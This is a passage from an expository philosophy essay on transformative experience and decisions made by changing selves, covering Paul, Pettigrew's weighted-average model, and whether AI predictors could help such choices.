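Few philosophers have accepted this solution. Villiger's review of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), describes three objections. First, if the unknown value of living as a parent can outweigh every other consideration, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what makes discovery valuable. If its value lies in how the new experience feels, nobody can know it beforehand. If it lies in something else, such as a wider range of experience, it is the sort of consideration that Paul has already said is not enough. Third, the wish to discover something new can't help a person decide between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and becoming a monk.

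The solution also suits some requests much better than others. Giang might well be curious about life with more frivolity in it. But a woman who wants to stop loving a violent husband wants to be safe, and finding out what it's like not to love him is hardly a reason for her to do it.

### Enhancements nobody has tried

Many defenders of human enhancement present it as the rational choice. In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) use Paul's work to argue, from three premises, that the person who would be enhanced sometimes cannot establish that enhancement is the rational choice.

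A choice is rational, by the person's own values, only if they have enough relevant information. Lyreskog and McKeown imagine a game show in which a contestant trying to win as much money as possible must choose between an orange, fluffy box and a purple, shiny one. These details don't help the contestant choose until the host says that purple boxes always contain more money.

The next premise is that nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience in advance. A person who can't swim can learn a good deal by watching swimmers, so learning to swim doesn't normally count as transformative. Lyreskog and McKeown contrast it with seeing the Earth from space, which many astronauts say changed their view of humanity and nature. The experience seemed no less profound for later astronauts who knew what earlier ones had reported. It did not always do them good. Buzz Aldrin came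 back from the Moon without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years.

The last premise is that some enhancements would be transformative. Lyreskog and McKeown mention raising someone's IQ to 500, joining several minds into one, and extending people's empathy as far as Persson and Savulescu would like. They compare the last to a man with no conscience acquiring one. If all three premises are true, there are enhancements that no one could rationally choose by their own values.

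Most disagreement is likely to be about the last premise, since the second is true by definition. The last premise is plausible for an IQ of 500, because nobody has ever had one, but less plausible for empathy. Persson and Savulescu want people to care about strangers as they already care about those close to them, and most people know what caring about someone is like, even if they can't imagine caring about everyone. Lyreskog and McKeown quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy who describes having the usual emotions "turned down". Someone like that might have a fair idea of what it would be like to have them turned up.

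Lyreskog and McKeown do not claim that most enhancements are transformative, and they would not ban those that are, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as becoming a parent or an astronaut. They also accept that someone could rationally choose an enhancement to explore a new state of mind. They want a wider group to help anyone considering a radical enhancement decide.

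Their argument is weak when applied to the modest drugs discussed so far, because James knows what it is like to judge some defendants without bias, and a counsellor with empathy fatigue probably remembers a time when her clients' grief did not exhaust her.

### Learning a value without learning what it is like

The replies to Paul mostly dispute her claim that a person must know what an experience is like in order to estimate its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to think she would value it too. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they would hate it.

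Friedman (2015) makes a similar point in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. She takes Paul to accept that a person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even if no shark has ever mauled them. They might conceivably enjoy it, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. Friedman asks why similar doubts should matter so much in deciding whether to have a child.

Dougherty and colleagues note that people can get evidence about an unfamiliar experience by watching how others behave, as well as from others' reports. For example, anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. They also point out that if Paul's argument worked, people could hardly make any decision rationally, because almost any decision might lead to some new kind of experience. A first date, for instance, might lead to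 parenthood.

Pettigrew shows how to include this kind of evidence in the calculation. A person who doesn't know their own utility for an outcome can list the values it might have and give each a probability, as they would for any other unknown fact. He imagines a bet in which someone wins a piece of toast with Vegemite if a coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing £1 has a utility of −1 for this person and refusing the bet has a utility of 0. The toast has a utility of 6 if they like Vegemite and −5 if they don't. A survey of people like them finds that 70% like it.

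| What happens | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and they like Vegemite | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 6 | 2.10 |
| Heads, and they dislike it | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | −5 | −0.75 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Expected utility of the bet | | | 0.85 |

They should take the bet, because its expected utility of 0.85 is more than 0. If only 30% of people liked Vegemite, the expected utility would be −1.35 and they should refuse. They can make either decision without knowing how Vegemite tastes.

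Paul could object that the 6 and the −5 are exactly what the person can't know. Pettigrew answers that the possible utilities are only numbers, so a person can consider each of them and gather evidence about which is theirs. His method replaces the unknown utility with probabilities for each possible one, and it is only as good as the evidence for those probabilities.

### Whether statistics about others apply to oneself

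The evidence about torture and the Mystery Closet is good because everyone agrees, but parents disagree about having children. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, and a study in which fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not. She considers the results mixed and doubts that anyone can tell from them whether they would be a contented parent.

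Even plentiful statistics about parents might not give any one person knowledge of their own chances. The philosopher Sarah Moss has made this doubt precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose that 50% of women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, do. A pregnant woman who is going to decline one, or who can't rule out declining one, does not know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. Prospective parents may have many traits that put them in a group with unusual results, and they may not know which traits matter.

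This seems right about knowledge, but people often have to act on probabilities they don't know to be correct. Pettigrew points out that one should stop relying on a survey of parents if their tastes in everything else turn out to be very different from one's own. Statistics can therefore mislead a person, but the person can also correct them. Dougherty and colleagues accept that the evidence about a life-changing choice may be too sparse or messy to support a precise estimate, but they regard this as an ordinary problem that could equally arise for a familiar experience.

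### Similar experiences and imagination

A person may also have had an experience similar to the new one. Someone who has hated every salty, savoury food they have tried, from soy sauce to anchovies, has good reason to avoid Vegemite. A nursery teacher who loves caring for children and doesn't mind the mess knows something about how much he would like being a father. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman makes the same point about people who have helped raise a much younger sibling.

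Tubig and Klein (2024) interviewed people who were at risk of dementia or close to someone who had it. In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, they also think that using an implant to improve memory or reasoning could be transformative, but that what these people say about it is still relevant. They think a childless friend who lives with new parents and helps raise their baby probably understands parenthood better than a stranger does.

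Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough of this experience may already know what being a parent is like, in which case having a child would not be transformative for them. This reply protects her definition, but her argument then applies to only some prospective parents, and each person must look at their own history to find out whether it applies to them.

Amy Kind argues that imagination can also help a person foresee such a change. People who can imagine an evening of babysitting can build up from there to imagining raising a child, though some are better at this than others. Nomy Arpaly argues that people's imaginations are poor and that they don't notice. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. This overconfidence can do harm, as when a family refuses to believe what a depressed relative tells them because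 they think they can imagine depression.

Paul is more sceptical than Kind. She suggests telling a Vietnam veteran that one knows what the war was like from seeing a graphic film about it. Her example is persuasive about knowing what the war was like, but less so about knowing its value, because a film can give someone very good reasons to stay out of a war. Imagination seems weakest for people who have never had a particular sense, such as a man blind from birth considering an operation that would let him see.

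Because Giang's change would be slow, he can collect this kind of evidence as he goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about love. Having coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but decades later each partner may have become someone they could not have imagined. Giang could spend one evening joking with Gail and see how he likes it before arranging another. The drawback is that he will have changed slightly each time he decides whether to continue.

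In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) concludes that experiences like parenthood raise no special difficulty for rational choice. She thinks people can know in advance what most experiences are like, so few cases fit Paul's strict definition. She is more interested in choices where the act of choosing changes the person. A rich plastic surgeon who decides to volunteer in a war zone may become a different person by making that decision, before she has seen any casualties. Chang believes that people can create new reasons by committing to an option, and that most theories of rational choice can't account for this because they treat a person's reasons as fixed before the choice. If she is right, Giang's decision to make room for frivolity could itself begin the change he wants, whatever Gail's jokes turn out to be.

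### What other people's reports leave out

Paul accepts that reports and statistics can help a person pick the option most likely to make them happy, but she objects that a person who relies on them alone leaves out their own point of view. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because, according to the statistics, childless people are happier. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother but has a child because, according to the statistics, she would be happier with one. Paul finds both choices bizarre.

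Dougherty and colleagues think the choice is still Anne's. She has learned from other parents that she was probably wrong about what would satisfy her, but she is still aiming at her own satisfaction. Pettigrew agrees. Someone who obeys a moral code they don't believe in, or copies their neighbours, is ignoring their own utilities, while someone who studies a survey to predict how they would feel is trying to find out what those utilities are. This seems a good answer to the charge that the choice isn't really Anne's. But learning from other parents in this way doesn't give her any understanding of the life she is choosing, which Paul also thinks is important. A woman may have to give up a career she loves to have a child, and knowing what she is giving it up for would help her accept the loss.

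Paul has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on doubts about the evidence. She supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, is content afterwards. Experts could reliably predict that the next patient would be content, but that would be a poor reason to have the operation, because the contentment would come from the operation changing the person. The vampires' enthusiasm may be a poor reason in the same way. It accurately describes how someone would feel as a vampire, but the person deciding is human. Better statistics wouldn't solve this, since even a perfectly accurate report would come from people who have already changed.

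### How well people forecast

The dispute is partly about what people can predict. Villiger describes a 2022 study in which Mathony and Messerli pooled earlier experiments on affective forecasting, people's predictions of their own future feelings. They found that people were no worse at predicting how they would feel about a transformative outcome than about a familiar one.

This counts against the idea that new kinds of experience are uniquely hard to predict. It does not show that people predict them well, because they may be equally poor at predicting familiar ones. Lyreskog and McKeown cite research suggesting that people are generally not very good at predicting what will satisfy them. People may also care about things other than how they feel. Someone could correctly predict that they would be happy as a parent without foreseeing that they would stop caring about their work.

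The psychologists Zimmerman and Ullman have studied how people judge things they haven't tried. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can reason from red and green ones, and someone who has never seen any grape can reason from other fruit. Molly Crockett's review of transformative experience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) mentions evidence that people may estimate the value of such experiences from the values they already place on other things. Dougherty and colleagues recommend roughly this method. It works well for grapes, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to become a vampire, because the change would alter the values they are reasoning from.

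Crockett explains that transformative experiences are hard to study because researchers can't usually produce them on demand. Laboratory studies of psychedelic drugs are an exception. Other researchers have questioned people at festivals and spiritual gatherings, or collected accounts of life-changing events in people's own words. But festivalgoers choose to attend, and people may describe an event differently years later, so Crockett suggests researchers may need to follow the same people over time.

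She also raises the possibility that a transformation makes a person lose access to what life was like before it. If so, even honest parents and vampires are imperfect witnesses, because they can describe their new life but may no longer be able to compare it fairly with the old one. A prospective parent may learn more from parents who kept a diary before they had children.

### Whether an AI system could close the gap

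People now ask AI systems for advice on decisions large and small. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that such a system would not solve Paul's problem. He assumes that it has no biases and draws the right conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, but he doubts that there are data to predict how someone would value an unfamiliar life.

Two people's utilities, like those of Giang's two selves, need not share a scale, and comparing them requires matching the scales at two points. Suppose a friend assigns parenthood a utility of 20. If the friend's 10 matches a prospective parent's 7, and the friend's 30 matches the prospective parent's 17, then halving the friend's number and adding 2 converts it to the prospective parent's scale. Parenthood would then be worth 12 to the prospective parent. With only one match, the friend's 20 could correspond to almost anything.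 Villiger calls such matches "utility value anchors" and thinks none seem to exist between people.

A system could instead use ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". These are easier to collect but less exact. The steps between the ratings may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and liking something is only part of valuing it. A system could also predict choices directly, as a streaming service does when it infers from someone's viewing that they prefer thrillers. But a childless person has no record of choices made with knowledge of parenthood, and other people also lacked that knowledge when they made their choices.

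In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal kind of prediction, a "personalised patient preference predictor", to help decide on treatment for patients who can't speak for themselves. It would learn from a patient's emails, blog posts and social media as well as from data about similar people. Villiger considers what such a system could do for someone thinking of having a child. It might count how many baby videos they watch, but to predict anything from that count it would need a generalisation drawn from other people, for instance that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. It could instead use a pattern in the person's own past, such as enjoying whatever they had written about warmly. The prediction would therefore rest either on other people's values about parenthood or on the person's own values about something else.

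Villiger also considers a "digital twin", an AI model trained on someone's personal data and then altered to resemble the parent they would become. The person could talk to it and get used to their later self. He notes that no one can build an accurate twin yet, and that how parenthood changes someone depends on the child they have. Even a good twin would only simulate having been a parent. He sees no reason to expect talking to it to work better than talking to a real parent who used to be like the person asking.

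He also argues that even an AI system that predicted all the values accurately could not determine how much a person's present preferences should count against their later ones, because that is a question about what ought to matter.

### Testing Villiger's conclusion

Villiger assumes that, with a few exceptions, people can learn the value of an unfamiliar kind of experience only by having it. Those who replied to Paul deny this. If Dougherty and colleagues are right about the Mystery Closet, a system that had read thousands of visitors' reports could tell Mary, before she went inside, that she would probably value the experience.

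His objection to the personalised predictor also seems to confuse the source of the evidence with the subject of the prediction. A doctor who prescribes a drug for high blood pressure relies on trials in other people to predict what will happen to this patient's blood pressure. Likewise, a prediction based on other parents could be about one person's own values, even though it might be wrong and would not explain why that person would value having a child.

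Anchors matter less when one option is clearly better. Nobody needs an exact conversion between two people's utilities to decide against torture, because any plausible conversion gives the same answer. The lack of anchors is a serious problem for a couple torn about having a child, since a small difference in the numbers could change the answer.

Villiger's argument is also in some tension with his earlier work. In his 2024 review he describes an account he published in 2023, on which someone can choose both rationally and authentically by reflecting on their past and present desires and consulting other people's reports. If so, an AI system should be able to help somewhat by finding parents who once had similar desires and passing on what they said. Villiger agrees that AI is good at finding existing information of this kind.

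Villiger's conclusion about present and later preferences is much harder to reject, because it holds even if these objections succeed. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the system correctly predicts every value and every change of value, and the question of which preferences to follow remains. Pettigrew's adopter has the same problem, with nothing left to find out and two sets of values that disagree. An AI system might still help someone think about the question. Villiger says that a conversation with one can prompt reflection, much as a talk with a friend can, and a system could explain the rules that philosophers have proposed. But it could not find the answer in data about the person.

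James doesn't have to decide how much his later self's opinion should count now, because his present and later selves agree. Giang would have to decide this even with a perfect forecast, because he would learn from it only that his later self will prefer the evenings with Gail and his present self prefers the serious reading.

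## Whether to choose by present values, later values or a mixture

In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker described Giang's difficulty in general terms. To judge whether people manage their lives prudently, an observer has to know what is good for them over a whole life. But people's ideas of the good change with their preferences, and the idea someone holds at one time may contradict the one they hold at another.

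Pettigrew's main example is a woman called Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to be a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work. Conservation leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so for now conservation would suit her better. But Aneri knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

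### Deciding by one self alone

Aneri could use the values she has when she decides, just as people use their current beliefs without worrying that they should use next year's. Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails because everyone's beliefs have the same aim, truth. Someone deciding for a group can therefore use her own best-informed beliefs without treating anyone unfairly. If she used only her own values, the others could complain that she had ignored theirs, and he thinks a person's later selves could make the same complaint.

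Pettigrew's example of Erik seems to show what is wrong with choosing by present values alone. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably not at ninety. A defender of present values can answer that Erik already wants his ninety-year-old self to enjoy himself, so his present values give him a reason to refuse. This answer doesn't help with Aneri, who now wants self-direction and not just enjoyment. If only her present values count, she should never take up a way of life she would come to value unless it also serves what she values now. Pettigrew calls this a "tyranny of the current self".

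The opposite rule is to use the values one will have when living with the result. This works for Erik, who will be ninety whatever he decides, but it often fails when the choice itself shapes the later values. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) gives two examples. In one, someone can be an academic in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they lead. Their later self would approve of either choice, so the rule can't pick one. In the other, someone considering marriage will become so perfectionist about it if they marry that they will prefer to be single, but if they stay single, they will prefer to be married. Their later self would disagree with either choice, so the rule rejects both.

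### The life that satisfies its own values best

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, avoids these problems by comparing how people would feel about each life while leading it and ignoring what they would think of lives they don't lead. Here are some invented utilities for the person thinking of marriage.

| | Utility to the married self | Utility to the single self |
|---|---|---|
| Being married | 6 | 5 |
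| Being single | 8 | 3 |

Each self prefers the life it doesn't have. Bykvist would compare only the utility each self gives its own life, 6 and 3, so this person should marry. They will then prefer to be single throughout the marriage. Bykvist accepts this kind of result and concludes, in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, that a life can be better for someone even if they would not rank it higher while leading it. Dennis McKerlie broadly agrees in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007) that when a choice will create one of two possible selves with conflicting preferences, a person should create the one who will be better off.

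The rule seems right for someone with no strong attachment to either life. But it gives no weight to the attachments a person already has, which is why Pettigrew rejects it. It might even favour the lobotomy in Paul's example, after which every patient is content. Bykvist could reply that someone who can barely care about anything doesn't favour their life very strongly. That is a fair reply about lobotomies, but it would not cover a treatment that made a surgeon love sorting buttons even more than she now loves surgery. The rule favours that treatment, but she has good reason to refuse it.

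### Values that only seem to change

Perhaps people's deepest values never change, and every apparent change only gives them a new way to satisfy those values, as learning to like broccoli gives a person a new way to enjoy food. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could explain much of what looks like a change in taste, including addiction and the effects of advertising.

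Like Giang, Aneri seems to value nothing throughout except getting whatever she prefers at the time, so the theory leads back to choosing the life that best satisfies its own values. The theory also has trouble with Chinara, a would-be novelist in another of Pettigrew's examples. While she is writing, Chinara will badly want to have finished a novel and will not much enjoy the work. She also expects to stop caring about having written it soon after she finishes. She will therefore never have what she wants while she wants it, and the theory implies that she should not start. Pettigrew thinks starting would be perfectly rational. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, also argue that people's fundamental preferences sometimes change, not just their information about how to satisfy them.

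Second-order desires can change along with a person's tastes, so they don't always provide a constant standard for choosing. *Big Decisions* (2006), by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. Beforehand he had not wanted to have the preferences of a boring parent, but afterwards he approved of having them, so his second-order desires could not settle whether he had chosen well. Ullmann-Margalit defined big decisions as choices that people make with full awareness, that change who they are and that they can't take back. The option they turned down also continues to trouble them. She doubted that people could make such decisions rationally in the usual sense, because the person before and the person after judge by different standards.

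Pettigrew gives second-order desires no special authority, and describes her proposal as close to letting those desires decide. In his 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier thinks second-order desires deserve more than the three pages they get.

### A single true set of values

If some things are objectively worth more than others, people whose values change may just be changing their minds about the facts. New parents, for example, sometimes say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. Choosing between present and later values would then depend on which self has better evidence about what matters.

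Pettigrew shows how this would work with Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is truly worth 9 or 1, and she is sure that civilian life is worth 5. Her estimate for the army is (0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5, so she is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she will be 90% sure one way or the other, and so will value a soldier's life at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present estimate already accounts for what she expects to learn, so she has no conflict with her later selves.

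But later opinions aren't always better informed. Someone who has just taken psilocybin may know that in ten minutes they will be convinced they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. So people have to judge whether their opinions will change because they learn something or for some other reason.

The main weakness of this theory is the number of facts it requires. Most people agree that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger, but the theory also requires a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew's example of Blandine makes this hard to believe. She wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to be a physicist, and it seems wrong to insist that one of these wishes must have been a mistake. The theory is more convincing about some moral changes. If James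 loses his racial bias, most people would say that he now sees defendants more accurately.

### A weighted average

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and later selves. The present self makes decisions on the group's behalf until the next self takes over. Pettigrew notes that the idea is old and that David Hume held a similar view.

To evaluate an option *a*, a person lists the ways things might turn out, including how their own values might develop. For each of these outcomes, *s*, they average the utilities that their different selves would give it. The value of the option is the expected utility worked out from these averages:

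value of *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × [α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + α₂U₂(*a*, *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a*, *s*)]

Here Σ means the sum over all the outcomes, P is the probability according to the person's present beliefs, and U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of the different selves. The weights α₁ to αₙ, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, determine how much each self counts. If all the selves have the same utilities, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

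Suppose conservation is worth 10 to Aneri under either set of values, while police work is worth 4 to her present self and 11 to her later self. She ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w*, which leaves 1 − *w* for her later self. Conservation is then worth 10 whatever the weight. Police work is worth 4*w* + 11(1 − *w*), or 11 − 7*w*, which is more than 10 only if *w* is less than one seventh.

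| Weight of the present self | Value of police work | Value of conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | Police |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 10 | Police |
| 1/7 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | Conservation |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Conservation |

The threshold is low because the present self would lose 6 if Aneri joined the police, while the later self would gain only 1. Joining is therefore the better choice only if the later self gets more than six times the present self's weight. The top row is the rule that counts only later values, and the bottom row is the rule that counts only present values.

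The calculation assumes that Aneri's values will certainly change if she joins the police. If there is only a probability *p* that they will, and police work remains worth 4 to her otherwise, joining is worth 4 + 7*p*(1 − *w*). Even if she gave her present self no weight, she should join only if *p* were more than six sevenths.

Ranking the options would not be enough. One self puts conservation first and the other puts police work first, so a simple vote would be a tie. It would also leave out how strongly each self feels.

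Pettigrew uses a weighted average rather than some other compromise because he thinks a compromise should be no further from anyone's values than it has to be. In the figures invented for Giang, his present self gives 3 to a year of evenings with Gail and 6 to a year of reading, and his later self gives 7 and 5. The plain average, 5 and 5.5, is closer to both selves than a compromise of 5 and 8 would be. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. The proof relies on measuring closeness as straight-line distance, which he defends separately.

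### Putting two selves on one scale

The averages are meaningful only if Aneri's 4 and her 11 are on the same scale. If the 11 should be 9, police work cannot have the highest average under any weighting. If it should be 25, police work has the highest average when her present self's weight is below five sevenths.

Pettigrew measures the utilities of a single self with gambles. Aneri names her best and worst outcomes and gives them any two numbers, such as 10 and 0. If she would be as happy with a particular job as with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 7.5. Her later self can do the same, but her best and worst outcomes may be different.

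One suggestion is to set the utility of every self's worst outcome at 0 and of its best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and gets utility 0, which raises the utility of the outcomes in between. Lemon ice cream would then become more valuable to Michael just because he had imagined a worse torture.

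The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a person could compare two other people's situations by imagining being each of them. Aneri would have to imagine being her later self, but on Paul's view, people facing a transformative experience can't do that.

Aneri could also look for something that both selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, but utilities belong to whole outcomes, and each outcome includes her job. A life with chocolate ice cream and police work is worth more to her later self than to her present self, because her later self values police work more.

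Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in utility. Suppose Aneri now gives shop work a utility of 3, police work 4 and conservation 10. After joining the police, she might judge that her liking for police work had grown by as much as the gap she used to feel between shop work and conservation. That gap is 7, so police work has risen from 4 to 11 on her old scale. A second comparison of this kind, for another outcome, fixes the rest of her new scale.

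This requires less of Aneri than an absolute measure of how strongly she feels, but she must remember accurately what she used to feel, and Crockett has suggested that people may lose this knowledge when they change. She can also make the comparison only after she has chosen and changed. Before then, she would have to rely on serving officers who remember their own early doubts, and on those officers being like her.

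### When risk is part of the value

Measuring utility with gambles assumes that a risk matters only because of what it might lead to. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this is sometimes false. Mountaineers would not value a climb in the same way if nothing could go wrong. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues. If she is still helping her students years later, she can take pride in that partly because she might have given up on them. Without the risk, her life would be different and perhaps less valuable, so Randell thinks comparing gambles with sure outcomes can't correctly measure the value of her life.

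Pettigrew does not claim that the method always works. He compares it to a thermometer, which can give a wrong reading without casting doubt on the existence of temperature. People also show how strongly they want something by how much they hope for it and how disappointed they are when they don't get it. The averaging could therefore still work if people had another way to measure utilities. Randell's point is a stronger objection to the next step, in which the formula multiplies utilities by probabilities. If the chance of failure adds value, the description of each outcome has to include the risks the person took to reach it.

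The philosopher Matthias Hild identified another problem caused by how outcomes are described. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. It may be a biography of the president, worth 3 to Maura and −5 to Noni, or a political drama, worth −5 to Maura and 3 to Noni. Each is 75% sure that it is the film she would like, so each gives the outing an expected utility of (0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 5) = 1. If they average their expected utilities, they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both averages are −1, so they should stay at home.

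The same puzzle can arise among one person's selves when beliefs and tastes change together. Pettigrew imagines a parent who learns more about an adopted child and whose preference for an outgoing or a quiet child changes with the evidence. He proposes averaging across the selves at the most detailed level, where the description includes everything any of them cares about. This seems right, since Maura and Noni agree about going only because each expects a different film. But someone making a big decision may not be able to list everything their later selves will care about.

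### Preferences a person does not have yet

The formula needs a number from every self for every outcome. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people may have no preference between some options, and that some changes involve gaining a new preference rather than reversing an old one. Someone who has never thought about living abroad may rank it neither above nor below staying at home. Any number given to their present self would be partly made up.

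Their book also reflects a shift in the debate, because it covers how preferences change as well as how to choose when they are going to change. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be consistent, so that someone who prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears, and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees, also prefers Bowie to the Bee Gees. If this person comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, at least one of their other preferences has to change. Anyone who helps a person change one preference may therefore change others that nobody mentioned.

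Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause people's choices. Many economists regard a preference as only a summary of what someone chooses. If they are right, Aneri's present choice would already reveal how much she cares about her later values, and there would be nothing left to average. Pettigrew rejects this view because he wants a theory that people can use while they are still deciding.

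### Whether past selves count

Blandine's past self would want her to join the band. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base their decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago. The philosopher Richard Hare gave the example of a classics graduate who gets an unexpected offer to drive trains, his dream as a small boy. Few people would tell him to accept for the sake of his younger self.

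The philosophers Derek Parfit and James Griffin suggested a harder case, which Pettigrew fills out. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should send for one, and many people find this hard to accept. Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed. He thinks terror is pushing Bill to act against values he still has, much as someone who cares about their health might reach for another chocolate. If so, the case does not show that past values matter.

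Pettigrew has a different reason for counting past selves, which is that people may owe them something. Suppose Blandine worked extra shifts for years to save for a life in music, and now wants to spend the money on a physics degree. Pettigrew suggests that benefiting from her younger self's sacrifices may create something like a debt of gratitude and oblige her to give that self's wishes some weight. Her younger self can no longer be disappointed, but neither can the dead, and people still keep promises to them. Blandine needn't pursue a life in music, but she might reasonably spend some of the money on it.

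### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on the weights people give their different selves, beyond requiring that the weights add up to 1. But following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves with whom the present self shares more memories, beliefs and values. He also denies that people must weight all their selves equally, since doing so might make them feel alienated from their own decisions.

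On this advice, a later self counts for less the more it differs from the present one, which favours modest changes like Giang's. If his invented figures share a scale, and reading would leave his values as they are, reading is worth 6 and the evenings with Gail are worth 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight given to his present self. The evenings are then worth more if *w* is below a quarter. But Giang also wishes to be less serious, and if his present self values becoming more like Gail, he might give the evenings 5 instead of 3. They would then be worth more if *w* is below a half.

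Weights that depend on similarity can also make plans unstable. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities when he retires. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that after retiring he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. In Pettigrew's version he can't reverse his decision, but suppose he could pay a small fee to join at forty and another to cancel at sixty.

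| | Weight at forty | Weight at sixty | Utility of charity | Utility of portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando at forty | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Fernando at sixty | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Retired Fernando | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

At forty, charity scores 7.6 and portraits 5.5, so he joins. At sixty, charity scores 4 and portraits 8, so he cancels, having paid two fees and gained nothing from them.

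The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised an objection of this kind to Parfit's view that people may care less about future selves who are less connected to them. Fernando could avoid the problem if all his selves always used the same weights, since they would then agree. Pettigrew accepts that people like Fernando can lose money in this way but denies that this makes them irrational, because each decision makes sense given the values and weights Fernando has at the time. Even if Pettigrew is right, someone planning a gradual change of values should expect to reconsider it along the way.

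Susanne Burri, in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), argues that the theory offers little practical guidance, because whether Fernando should join the scheme depends on weights that the theory leaves open. Pettigrew's advice about similarity favours Fernando's present self, who prefers charity. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants quirky portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. On the same advice, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better.

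Pettigrew's formula allows this, since it doesn't restrict the reasons for choosing a weight. But whoever sets the weights then has to decide which values are morally better, and a helper who sets them for someone else could choose weights that give the result the helper prefers. Burri still recommends the book to people facing such choices, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. In Aneri's case, the formula at least shows her what she has to decide. With these figures, she should join the police only if she is willing to give her later self more than six times as much weight as her present self.

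## Whether approval, before or after, shows that a change was good

Aneri can decide for herself how much weight to give her later self. A friend who helps her choose, or a government that steers people towards certain choices, also needs a way to tell whether the help did any good. The simplest way is to ask the person afterwards. If Aneri is glad she joined the police, her friend's advice seems to have been sound.

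### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by predicting that they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning.

The same reasoning gives a terrible answer for Deborah, whom Pettigrew modelled on one of Harman's examples. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will come to love her child and will not wish she had had a different, healthier one instead. The fact that she would later be glad she conceived now does not give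 her a reason to do so.

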